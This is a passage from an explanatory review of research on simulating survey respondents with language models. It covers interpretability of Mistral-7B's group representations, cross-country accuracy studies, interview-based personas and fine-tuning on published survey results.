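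Almost no ordinary test would reveal that error. It doesn't affect the results for Republicans, and it has little effect on those for Black adults if few of them are Republicans. To find it, a researcher has to compare answers for Black Republicans specifically. If one adult in a hundred is a Black Republican, even a survey of 9,750 people includes only about 98 of them, which gives a margin of error of 10 points. That sample is large enough to detect a 29-point error, but not a 5-point one.

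Pollsters can estimate opinion in small groups with multilevel regression and poststratification, which Shor and colleagues describe as state of the art. It would estimate the views of Black Republicans partly from those of other Republicans and other Black adults, then combine the groups according to their shares of the population. These estimates can also be wrong when a small group's views differ from those of the larger groups it belongs to. But the method uses human answers to the question, so it can be used to estimate how much party and race each matter on that issue. A language model given a persona relies on associations between demographics and opinions that it learned in training, which may be much too strong or come from a different issue.

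Shor and colleagues found that newer models improved too little on older ones to suggest that further development would solve these problems. But their draft dates from January 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Ratto's study and Pew's are better evidence about recent models. Both still found large errors for some groups, although neither focused on rare combinations like this one.

### What a model contains and what it uses

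A model that gives wrong answers for a group may have learned nothing accurate about that group, or it may have learned something accurate and failed to use it. Comparing the model's answers with survey results can't show which happened, because the comparison covers only the answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examines the internals of Mistral-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters.

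Robbani began with real answers from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. He defined 169 groups by pairs of attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and kept only those with at least 30 respondents. For every two groups defined by the same kinds of attributes, he measured how far apart their answers were, averaging the Wasserstein distance over as many as 300 questions. These distances form a kind of map of public opinion, in which groups with similar answers are close together.

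Robbani then made the same kind of map from the model's activations. He gave Mistral a short description of each group and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, at 1,089 places in the model. Most of these places were attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. Mistral has 32 layers with 32 heads each. At each place, he measured how similar the activations were for each pair of groups and checked whether groups close together in the model were also close together in Pew's data. He used a rank correlation for this comparison, which would be 1 if the distances had the same order in both maps.

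With 1,024 heads to choose from, some will match the survey by luck. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head could still reach a correlation of roughly 0.34 to 0.46. Robbani therefore also picked the best heads using some of the prompts, or some of the groups, and scored them on the rest. The first column of figures below gives the range from these two checks. The second gives one particular head's correlation across all the attributes, as a share of the highest that measurement noise would allow.

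| Attributes defining the groups | Correlation at the best heads | One head's share of the possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 74% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 70% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 68% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 69% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 53% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 39% |

So the model does contain a fairly accurate arrangement of many groups, and similar wording in the group descriptions does not fully explain it. After Robbani controlled for this similarity, the same head still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six kinds of group. For the sixth, race and religion, the correlation was 0.23, which could be chance. The arrangement was generally weaker for groups defined partly by race, so the model may lack information about some of them as well as failing to use the information it has.

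Robbani next tested whether the information affects the answers by replacing the entire identity in the prompt with another group's and measuring how far the predicted response distribution moved. The shift was less than 2% of the model's prediction error. For example, if the prediction was 0.30 away from the real distribution, swapping the identity would move it by less than 0.006. The predictions also did not consistently move towards the new group's real answers. A survey run this way would show almost no differences between groups, an extreme case of compression.

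Robbani also changed the activations directly by running the model on one group's description and copying the activations of all the heads in a layer into a run for another group. If the answers changed, that layer was helping to carry the identity into the answer. He repeated this for all 32 layers and all six kinds of group. The clearest effect was in one of the kinds of group that the model arranged least accurately. For the most accurately arranged kind, no single layer had an effect that survived correction for the number of tests. Accurate information at some point in the model therefore did not necessarily influence the output.

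Robbani predicted each group's opinions from the model's activations instead of its answers, by fitting a simple formula to the 128 numbers produced by one head, using human answers from all the other groups. The predictions were 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers, but they recovered almost none of the order of the groups on individual questions. The formula may have gained much of its accuracy by learning how people in general answer, which would make it no more useful for subgroups than the survey average.

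The 2% figure can't apply to language models in general, because larger post-trained models respond much more to personas. A persona brought GPT-4.1-mini's answers much closer to real ones, and the models Chen and colleagues tested changed their answers far too much from group to group. Robbani's experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the main results come from a base model. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, such as to answer as a Republican, so it could turn a weak response to identity into an excessive one.

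That would fit with the base models tested by Grief-Albert and colleagues, which understated group differences, while their post-trained versions exaggerated them. But the base models, one of which had only 7 billion parameters, still showed about 70% of the real distance between groups, and noise is unlikely to account for all of that. Grief-Albert and colleagues used interview prompts, which may bring out the identity more strongly than a multiple-choice question does. The finding that identity barely affected the answers may therefore be specific to Mistral-7B and the way Robbani prompted it.

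Running both kinds of test on base and post-trained versions of a much larger open model would show whether the change comes from size or from training. If the internal map stayed the same while the effect of swapping identities grew from far too small to far too large, the model would have adequate information about groups, and the error would come from how strongly it uses that information. If the map changed to place Democrats and Republicans further apart than they are in Pew's data, the exaggeration would already be present before the model chose an answer.

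## Using the method across countries

Most tests of simulated respondents use American surveys, though a cheap substitute for polling would be most valuable in countries with few polls. Models are often less accurate outside the United States, and researchers disagree about why. A researcher can address some possible causes by translating the prompt or testing against a newer survey, but cannot add to a model's training text, and no model can infer opinions from demographics that do not predict them.

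### Six countries and one question

Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose between the environment and economic growth. They built personas from the ethnicity, sex, age, education and social class of respondents to the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, interviewed between 2010 and 2014 in the United States, Sweden, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and Brazil. They wrote the prompts in Swedish, Japanese and Portuguese for Sweden, Japan and Brazil, and in English for the other countries. They told the model to reason before answering and not to give politically correct answers. They simulated each respondent 100 times at a temperature of 0.2 and averaged the agreement with the person's real answer.

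Cohen's kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa. The correlations in the paper imply a value of roughly 0.18 for Sweden and values close to zero for Singapore and Brazil. So the simulation had modest success with individuals in the United States and Sweden, and almost none in the other four countries.

Qu and Wang attribute the difference mainly to culture. They coded each country as Western or not, developed or not, and English-speaking or not, and correlated each code with kappa. The correlation was 0.971 for Western culture, 0.557 for development and 0.101 for English.

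The 0.971 correlation between being Western and kappa rests on six countries, only two of which count as Western. If the six kappas had fallen in random order, the two Western countries would have taken the top two places one time in 15. Any other trait that only the United States and Sweden share among the six would have the same correlation with kappa. For example, they are the only two that the WVS surveyed in 2011. The paper also concludes that the model does better in English-speaking countries, but a correlation of 0.101 across six countries is no evidence of that. The comparison used one question, so it can't show whether the model would also do best in the same countries on religion or trust.

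### One answer for every persona

Qu and Wang ran further tests on the American respondents, adding a question about which party people would vote for. Some personas also included attitudes. For the environmental questions, these were five facts such as membership of an environmental organisation, donations and confidence in such organisations. For the voting question, it was the person's position on a left–right scale.

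| Question | Persona | Options | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | Demographics only | 2 | 38.07% | 0.000 |
| Environment or growth | With five environmental attitudes | 2 | 66.83% | 0.270 |
| Party | Demographics only | 2 | 54.71% | 0.145 |
| Party | With ideology | 2 | 65.92% | 0.306 |
| Party | With ideology | 4 | 29.21% | 0.109 |

The top row suggests that GPT-3.5 gave every persona the same answer. When one set of answers never varies, kappa is exactly zero and Cramér's V, the paper's other measure of association, is undefined. The paper gives no V for this row. The agreement of 38.07% also matches the 38.1% of Americans who put the environment first in 2011. The model therefore almost certainly chose the environment for every persona, whatever their age, sex, ethnicity, education or class, though the paper does not mention this.

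If demographics alone gave a kappa of zero in the United States, the American kappa of 0.239 must have come from the environmental attitudes, which the WVS recorded in all six countries. The country comparison then measures how well GPT-3.5 can predict a person's choice between the environment and growth from their environmental attitudes. That depends on the model, but also on how closely those attitudes are related to that choice among real people in each country.

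Suppose half the people in each of two countries belong to a green group. In country A, 80% of members and 20% of non-members put the environment first. In country B, the shares are 55% and 45%. A model that has these exact figures and gives each persona its group's majority answer will be right for 80% of people in A and 55% in B. Its kappa will be 0.6 in A and 0.1 in B, even though its information about both countries is equally accurate. Qu and Wang did not fit a regression to the human answers, so their results don't show how much of the gap between the United States and South Africa comes from differences in how well the personas' traits predict people's answers.

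The constant answer also complicates their findings about political lean. They report that simulated Americans chose the environment 6.10 points less often than real ones, a conservative shift, but chose the Democrats 16.33 points more often, a liberal shift. With demographics alone, however, GPT-3.5's error on the environment question was about 62 points in the liberal direction. The conservative shift must come from the version with attitudes, in which the reported agreement and kappa imply that about 31% of personas chose the environment. Adding five facts about each person therefore reversed the direction of the error on this question. Boelaert and colleagues, in their account of machine bias, found that the direction of error changed from one topic to the next, and here it also changed with the content of the persona.

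Qu and Wang also conclude that more options make simulation harder, because kappa for the vote fell from 0.306 with two options to 0.109 with four. However, the two-option test left out everyone who had named another party, didn't know or would not vote. The four-option test included them, and they are hard to predict from a left–right position. A fair test would keep the same respondents and change only the options.

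Within the United States, kappa on the environment question was higher for white people, older people, the upper and middle classes and graduates, and slightly higher for men. Apart from age, this resembles the pattern Ratto later found in much stronger models. As with the country comparison, the cause is ambiguous, since environmental attitudes may predict the choice better among graduates than among other people.

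### How large the gaps between countries are

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, used a newer model, GPT-4o, to test whether simulated Americans and Chinese people differ in the same ways as real ones. They built personas from the age, gender, state or province, education, marital status, occupation and income of 2,507 American and 2,429 Chinese respondents to the seventh WVS wave. Their paper gives the average answer to each question in each country, so readers can compare the simulated gap between the countries with the real one.

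| Subject | Questions | Gap in the right direction | Size of those simulated gaps relative to the real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, family and gender roles | 9 | 9 | 0.9 to 7.9 times (median 1.9) |
| Trust in other people | 6 | 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 times |
| What is morally justifiable | 8 | 3 | 0.5 to 1.0 times |

GPT-4o exaggerated most differences between the two countries in social values and nearly erased the differences in trust. It reversed three differences on the moral questions, and two others disappeared because all the simulated people in both countries condemned stealing and terrorism. The largest exaggeration was on whether work is a duty towards society. On a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly), real Americans averaged 2.4 and real Chinese people 2.0, so most people in both countries agreed. Simulated Americans averaged 4.9, so nearly all of them disagreed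 strongly.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model portrays Americans as more progressive than they are. Some answers support this. Simulated Americans were more opposed than real Americans to giving men priority for scarce jobs, and more favourable to gay parents. When rating how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, simulated Americans averaged 8.0 and real Americans 6.6. The simulated average was also too high for China, at 5.7 instead of 2.3. But they also cite the trust questions as evidence, and those answers seem to show the opposite. On the prompt's scale, where 1 means complete trust and 4 means none, simulated Americans averaged 2.9 for people of another religion and real Americans 2.2, so the simulated ones were less trusting.

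The same paper used ANES respondents to simulate presidential elections, and its results show how much familiarity with a country can help a model. With an ordinary persona, GPT-4o picked the wrong winner in eight states in both 2016 and 2020. With an added instruction to consider each state's voting history, it missed two states in 2016 and one in 2020. Before the 2024 election, it correctly forecast a Trump victory. But the second prompt also made every persona in Alaska and Wyoming vote Republican and every persona in Hawaii and Vermont vote Democratic, because the model's information about which party usually wins each state overrode the personas. A model would have less of this information for a country whose elections get less coverage.

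### Voters in Germany and trust in Chile

Germany has plenty of polling and online text, so it is a useful test of whether the method's success with American voters carries over. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2024), made personas of respondents to the 2017 German Longitudinal Election Study and asked GPT-3.5 how each had voted. The simulated results were inaccurate and overstated support for the Greens and the Left. The model captured the votes of typical groups, such as people who identify with a party, but not the mix of reasons that move other voters. Similarly, in the GPT-3 study, predictions were good for strong partisans and poor for independents. Germany also has more parties than the United States, which makes guessing a vote from a left–right position less reliable.

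*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with a face-to-face probability survey of 1,482 people in Chile from August and September 2024. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 32B) answered 16 questions about the economy, politics and trust in institutions. One version of the persona contained region, area, age, sex, education, socioeconomic group and occupation, and the other added political interest and ideology.

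The paper's high scores on trust appear to come from models giving every persona the same answer. For trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all matched real answers exactly 94.0% of the time, which would be a strange coincidence if they were responding to the personas. If a model gives everyone the answer that 94% of real people gave, its recall (the share of real answers the model finds, averaged over the options and weighted by how many real people chose each) is 0.94. Its precision (the share of the model's answers that are right, averaged in the same way) is 0.94², or about 0.883. The paper reports 0.940 and 0.883. The recall and precision that the two GPT models share for trust in Congress, 0.893 and 0.797, fit the same formula.

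These models seem to have learned that most Chileans distrust their parties and Congress, and to have given that answer for every persona. The answer is correct and useful to someone who wants only the majority view, but it doesn't show that the personas worked, because giving the most common answer for every respondent would have scored the same. On the country's current economic situation, which divides people more, 13 models matched between 44% and 55% of respondents. Adding political attitudes to the persona raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement from 53% to 55% and lowered GPT-4o's from 49% to 44%.

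González-Bustamante and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women or between urban and rural areas. People aged 45 to 59 were the only age group that GPT-4o-mini matched significantly better than the youngest adults, by 3.4 points on a combined score of precision and recall. If a model gives everyone the majority answer, its accuracy for a group depends only on how many members gave that answer. The model can therefore score well on a group it has learned nothing about, and equal scores across groups don't show that it is unbiased.

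### Models made in China

If where a model's training text came from and its developers' culture determined whose opinions it reproduces, Chinese models should simulate Chinese people best. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, both from Chinese companies, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. It used data from 2,457 respondents to the 2020 ANES in the United States and 2,000 participants in Zuobiao, a Chinese online survey of political ideology.

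The models were not consistently better at simulating respondents from the country where they were developed. DeepSeek-V3 had its clearest lead on an American question about abortion, where it matched 53% of respondents and no other model exceeded 46%. The four models were about equally accurate on most Chinese questions. The exception was a question about whether a rich person deserves better medical services, where Qwen2.5 matched 54% of respondents and DeepSeek-V3 only 36%.

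Qi and colleagues traced Qwen2.5's lead on that question to a nearly constant answer rather than local knowledge. Whenever the persona had a low income, Qwen2.5 gave the same answer 99.89% of the time, and 55% of the real low-income respondents happened to agree with it. The other three models matched only 11% to 14% of this group. Random guessing among the four options would have matched 25%, so these models were evidently giving confident but wrong answers about what poorer Chinese people think.

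The researchers also tried DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, but on average 57% of its replies were unusable, often because it was still reasoning when it reached the length limit. Some of its replies to the Chinese questions were official statements rather than answers an ordinary citizen would give a pollster. When asked about foreign aid, for example, it praised the Chinese government's humanitarian record and chose none of the options.

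The study cannot show whether the models simulate Americans' opinions better than Chinese people's, because the American personas included party, ideology, religion and race, while the Chinese ones had only gender, age, education and income. Also, 83% of the Chinese participants had a college degree, a far higher share than in the population, so even a model that matched their answers perfectly would not have matched Chinese public opinion.

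Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of persona in every country to three small open models: Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China. The 63 personas combined country, sex, age group and education. Each answered a WVS question about how important God is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 10, 100 times. Poland was not in the survey's seventh wave, so the study used Slovakia instead. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, divided by its maximum of 9.

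| Personas | Bielik-11B (Poland) | Gemma3-12B (United States) | Qwen3-4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| American | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its own country, and the results of the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, for China were the worst of all. About 52% of real Chinese respondents chose 1, while Qwen3-4B mostly answered 7 or 8 for Chinese personas. The other two models did better for China, but so would a program that always answered 1. It would score about 0.20, because the real answers cluster at the low end of the scale, with an average of 2.8. Gemma3 did no better than that, and Bielik only slightly better. American answers cluster at both ends of the scale, so no single answer would match them well. Czolgowski and Iyasele recognise that the shape of a country's response distribution affects the score,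 which is another reason not to treat a ranking of countries as a ranking of a model's cultural knowledge.

They describe Gemma3 as answering 7 for nearly every persona in all three countries, but always answering 7 would put it at least 0.47 from the Chinese average, more than twice the distance in the table. Either Gemma3 gave much lower answers for Chinese personas or the table's figure is wrong.

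The researchers then gave Bielik further training on the five personas with the largest errors, all American. The training data were the most common answers that real people matching those personas gave to 236 questions on subjects other than religion. The distance on the question about God fell by 16.8%, and all five personas improved. But after the training, the five personas with the largest errors were all elderly Chinese people. A correction for one country can therefore damage the results for another, and an average over all countries might not reveal the damage. Training on only the most common answers may also teach a model to ignore minority views.

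### Naming the country and translating the prompt

The simplest remedy for a model that answers like an American is to tell it which country the persona lives in, though this does not always make the answers more accurate. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an early study of Anthropic's Claude, found that naming a country moved the answers towards those of its people but could also bring out stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers more like those of people who speak these languages. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Tao and colleagues in which naming the country improved later GPT models' answers for 71–81% of countries. When Qu and Wang told GPT-3.5 that the American voters it was simulating were Japanese, its answers agreed poorly with those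 of the real voters.

Most studies of prompt language cover one or two countries. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, in eight languages across ten countries. They used estimation on 144 WVS questions, without demographic personas. They chose countries where the WVS had used a single language and took the translations from the WVS questionnaires. Their score is one minus the Wasserstein distance as a share of its maximum, so 1 is a perfect match. On a four-option question, a score of 0.90 means that answers are off by an average of 0.3 places on the scale.

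| Country | Eight models: English, no country named | Eight models: English, country named | Eight models: local language, country named | GPT-5: English, country named | GPT-5: local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.912 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.859 | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
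| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.898 | 0.888 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.906 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.915 | 0.913 |

Averaged over the models, naming the country helped everywhere, and using the local language helped a little more. Liu and colleagues report that the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. With GPT-5, however, most of the advantage disappeared once the prompt named the country. The local language helped clearly in Japan and Vietnam, made almost no difference in China, South Korea and Germany, and slightly worsened the results in the three Latin American countries. The advantage probably shrank with GPT-5 because a question in Japanese mainly indicates that the answer should be Japanese, which a stronger model can infer from the country's name. Spanish is a weak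 clue to the country because so many countries use it, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it may push a model towards the average opinion of Spanish speakers.

Qi and colleagues repeated their Chinese test with prompts in Chinese and found no consistent gain. Chinese prompts helped most models on the question about medical services for the rich, and helped Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o on another, but gave DeepSeek-V3 no notable advantage on most questions. These models answered as individuals with demographic profiles, so the small benefit Liu and colleagues found for estimation may not carry over to emulation. The safest course for a new country is to name it in the prompt and test prompts in both English and the local language on some questions with known answers.

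### Why accuracy differs between countries

Researchers most often attribute differences in accuracy between countries to a shortage of training text from some of them. People in rich and English-speaking countries write much of the internet, so a model has more evidence about their opinions. The global results of Liu and colleagues partly fit this explanation. With an English prompt that named no country, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). On a four-option question, the American and Egyptian scores correspond to average errors of about 0.3 and 0.6 places.

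But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Mongolia and Slovakia scored surprisingly high and China rather low, although there is far more text in Chinese than in Mongolian or Slovak. This test also prompted the models only for how "humans" might respond, so the sensible answer was a world average, and countries with unusual opinions would score badly however much the training data covered them. Liu and colleagues found that the models matched a country better when its people's answers were close to the average of all 66 countries. That average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did, and matched every country better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 or Aya-23 did.

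The content of the text a model learns from may matter as much as the amount. Qwen3-4B presumably learned from a lot of Chinese text but still portrayed Chinese people as religious, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered with official statements. Online text overrepresents people with the time, education and freedom to publish, and post-training then changes how a model portrays them. This would explain why Chinese models don't simulate Chinese opinion more accurately than other models do, but it is a guess because none of these studies examined the training data.

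Translation is a weaker explanation. If language were the main obstacle, prompts in the local language should remove most of the deficit, but for GPT-5 they changed little once the prompt named the country. In Qu and Wang's study, kappas were near zero for Singapore and South Africa even though the prompts were in English. English is an official language in both countries, but most South Africans speak another language at home, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

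Comparing models with old surveys may understate their accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared answers to 75 questions from the last three WVS waves and found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the newest wave best. They ran this test only on countries whose latest results the models already matched fairly well, which may have produced part of the trend. Still, opinions do change, as American views on the environment and growth did between 2011 and 2017, so a model that accurately reproduced recent opinion would not match the 2011 answers. Survey age does not explain the differences between Qu and Wang's six countries, though, because the two successful simulations used surveys from 2011 and the failures used both older and newer ones. GPT-3.5 was also about as accurate for Americans surveyed in 2017 as for those surveyed in 2011.

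The remaining explanation is that demographics predict opinions less well in some places. In the United States, party and ideology are tied to answers on a wide range of subjects. But in the Taiwanese survey that Ku and colleagues used, background facts, including party, barely helped predict answers. This explanation applies to tests that match individuals, such as Qu and Wang's, and to comparisons of groups within a country. It can't explain the gap between Egypt and the United States in the global study, because the models there estimated opinion for whole countries without using demographics.

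Thin or unrepresentative text is therefore the better explanation for errors in a country's overall results, and weak predictors may explain much of the poor agreement with individuals. A researcher can separate the two explanations by fitting a regression to half of each country's respondents, then testing both it and the language model on the other half. Suppose the regression reached a kappa of 0.30 for Americans and 0.01 for South Africans on the environment question. GPT-3.5's kappas of 0.239 and 0.006 would then be close to the best possible with those personas. If the regression reached 0.30 in both countries, the South African personas would also have contained useful information that the model failed to use. Qu and Wang's data would be enough to run this test.

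## Correcting the results with more information and human answers

If a persona lacks the facts that predict an answer, a researcher can collect more facts about the people being simulated. If the model uses the facts badly, the researcher can train it on the results of past surveys. To measure the error that remains on a new question, the researcher still has to ask some real people that question, and can then use their answers to correct the simulation.

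### Interviews and survey answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected far more about each person than a survey file usually holds. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. They then took the General Social Survey (GSS) and other tests. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 150 GSS questions as each participant. The prompt never included the participant's answer to the question being predicted, and the researchers dropped questions that overlapped closely with the interview or with other GSS questions.

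| Source of the prediction | Exact answers on the GSS |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographics, Opus 5.5 was just one point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Given both interviews and survey answers, it was 13.5 points more accurate than that baseline, about two-thirds of the way to the participants' consistency with their own answers. Deleting a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten GSS questions and gave a basis for inferring their answers to about four in ten, so the model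 was partly looking up what they had already said.

The richer personas also reduced the distortions in the sample as a whole. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times the human one with demographic personas, and 0.87 times with personas that included interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 in the human data, 0.57 with demographic personas and 0.38 with the richer ones. These are large improvements, but someone studying polarisation with the richer personas would still overestimate it considerably.

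Accuracy became more even across most groups. With demographics alone, it differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups and by 6.9 points between levels of education. With interviews and survey answers, these gaps shrank to 5.2 and 2.7 points, no larger than the gaps in how consistently the participants answered. But the gap between levels of religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews without survey answers widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

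The participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of tests, or about $63,000 in total. A researcher with only one question would do better to spend that money asking people directly. The interviews are worth the cost only if researchers reuse them for many later questions, and the simulated sample cannot be more representative than the people who agreed to talk for two hours.

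Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are less optimistic about predicting individuals. Using four public datasets, they split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Much of the accuracy that such studies report came from predicting the average. The stable part of the deviations was mostly specific to particular questions rather than a general tendency of the person. Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning all left most of this question-specific part unpredicted.

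The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On questions with ordered answers, Opus 5.5's answers with the richest personas had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants' answers. This corresponds to 41% of the variation between people, so a simulation can get 73% of answers exactly right and still miss more than half of the differences between people. Some of the remaining variation comes from people answering inconsistently, which no persona could predict.

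### Values, shopping histories and film reviews

A few survey answers about basic values may be a cheaper substitute for interviews. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned each respondent's answers to the WVS questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map into short descriptions. The map places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B, then used the descriptions to answer other WVS questions as those respondents.

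In most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted the country's average answers better than demographic personas or the country's name did. The ten countries ranged from Ghana to Sweden, and the gains were largest in places like Ghana that language models usually portray inaccurately. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference. Part of the poor accuracy outside the West therefore seems to come from what demographic personas leave out. However, the value personas had an advantage because they contained real answers from the same people in the same survey.

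The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but on an ordered scale it also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues avoid this with a second adjustment:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is the option's position on the scale and T is the temperature. The researcher chooses β to keep the average answer unchanged, so the adjustment doesn't correct any error in the average. When Abels and colleagues set T using human answers to other questions, the spread of the simulated answers came much closer to that of the human answers.

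Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, instead increase variety inside the model by adding a vector for each demographic attribute, plus random noise, to its activations. They report closer matches with the WVS in several open models. The noise can make simulated people with the same profile differ from one another, but it contains no information about how real people with that profile differ.

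Researchers without a suitable survey might try building personas from other records. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to infer personas from film reviews, shopping histories and answers to unrelated surveys, then tested them on five surveys. On three of the five, a prompt that named a single attribute, such as the person's sex, did better than all of these personas. On the GSS, the total variation distance from the human answers was 0.151 with a single attribute, 0.163 with shopping histories and 0.169 with film reviews.

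One reason is that the model had to guess each person's age, sex and party from the records, and wrong guesses put people in the wrong group. When Lee and colleagues grouped personas by the survey respondents' real demographics, the error fell in all 12 comparisons, though on the GSS it never fell below 0.151. Personas built from most of a respondent's GSS answers did better on the remaining GSS questions. In three random splits of the questions, their distances were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single attribute. Extra detail therefore helps when it comes from the right people and concerns subjects close to the question, which usually requires an existing survey of those people.

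### Training the model on past surveys

Many survey organisations publish how each group answered each question, and researchers can use these results to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, compiled a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training part has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups, such as people living in the South. For each group and question, the training adjusts the model to reduce

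D = Σₖ p(k) × ln(p(k)/q(k))

where p(k) is the share of the group that chose option k and q(k) is the model's probability for it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. In the earlier example about Democrats' household finances, the token probabilities, which put 90% on one option, give a D of 0.77, while the stated percentages give 0.007. The training therefore penalises loss of spread directly.

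Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models and tested them on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the GSS, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. The distances before fine-tuning are for each model's best prompt.

| | Pew, best prompt | Pew, fine-tuned | GSS, best prompt | GSS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
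| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Second human sample | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

Fine-tuning removed about a third to two-fifths of the distance on both surveys. The small models, once fine-tuned, did better than the 70-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The remaining distance was three to four times what sampling error would produce. More data would reduce it, but slowly. A quarter of the training data gave 72–78% of the full improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B only to a distance of about 0.07.

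Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B helped all 22 training groups by similar amounts, closing 38% to 54% of the gap between prompting and a second human sample. It closed a similar share, 43–45% on average, in groups missing from the training data, such as age bands. When the prompt specified different education levels, the trained model's answers differed in roughly the way real people's do, although it had trained on only two of the six levels.

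In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey (WVS) to match the answers of whole countries. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the WVS for groups within one country, Singapore. They trained seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on the most common answer of 50 groups to each of 214 questions, then tested them on 48 new combinations, such as older Malays or Indian Muslims. The models' average accuracy rose from 45% to 62%. The best model reached 72%, compared with 57% for GPT-4.1 without this training.

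The training data left out these groups but contained every test question, with answers from overlapping groups drawn from the same 2,012 respondents. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the groups had the same most common answer. A lookup table that gave every group the country's most common answer might also have scored well, so much of the gain may come from learning about the questions rather than the groups.

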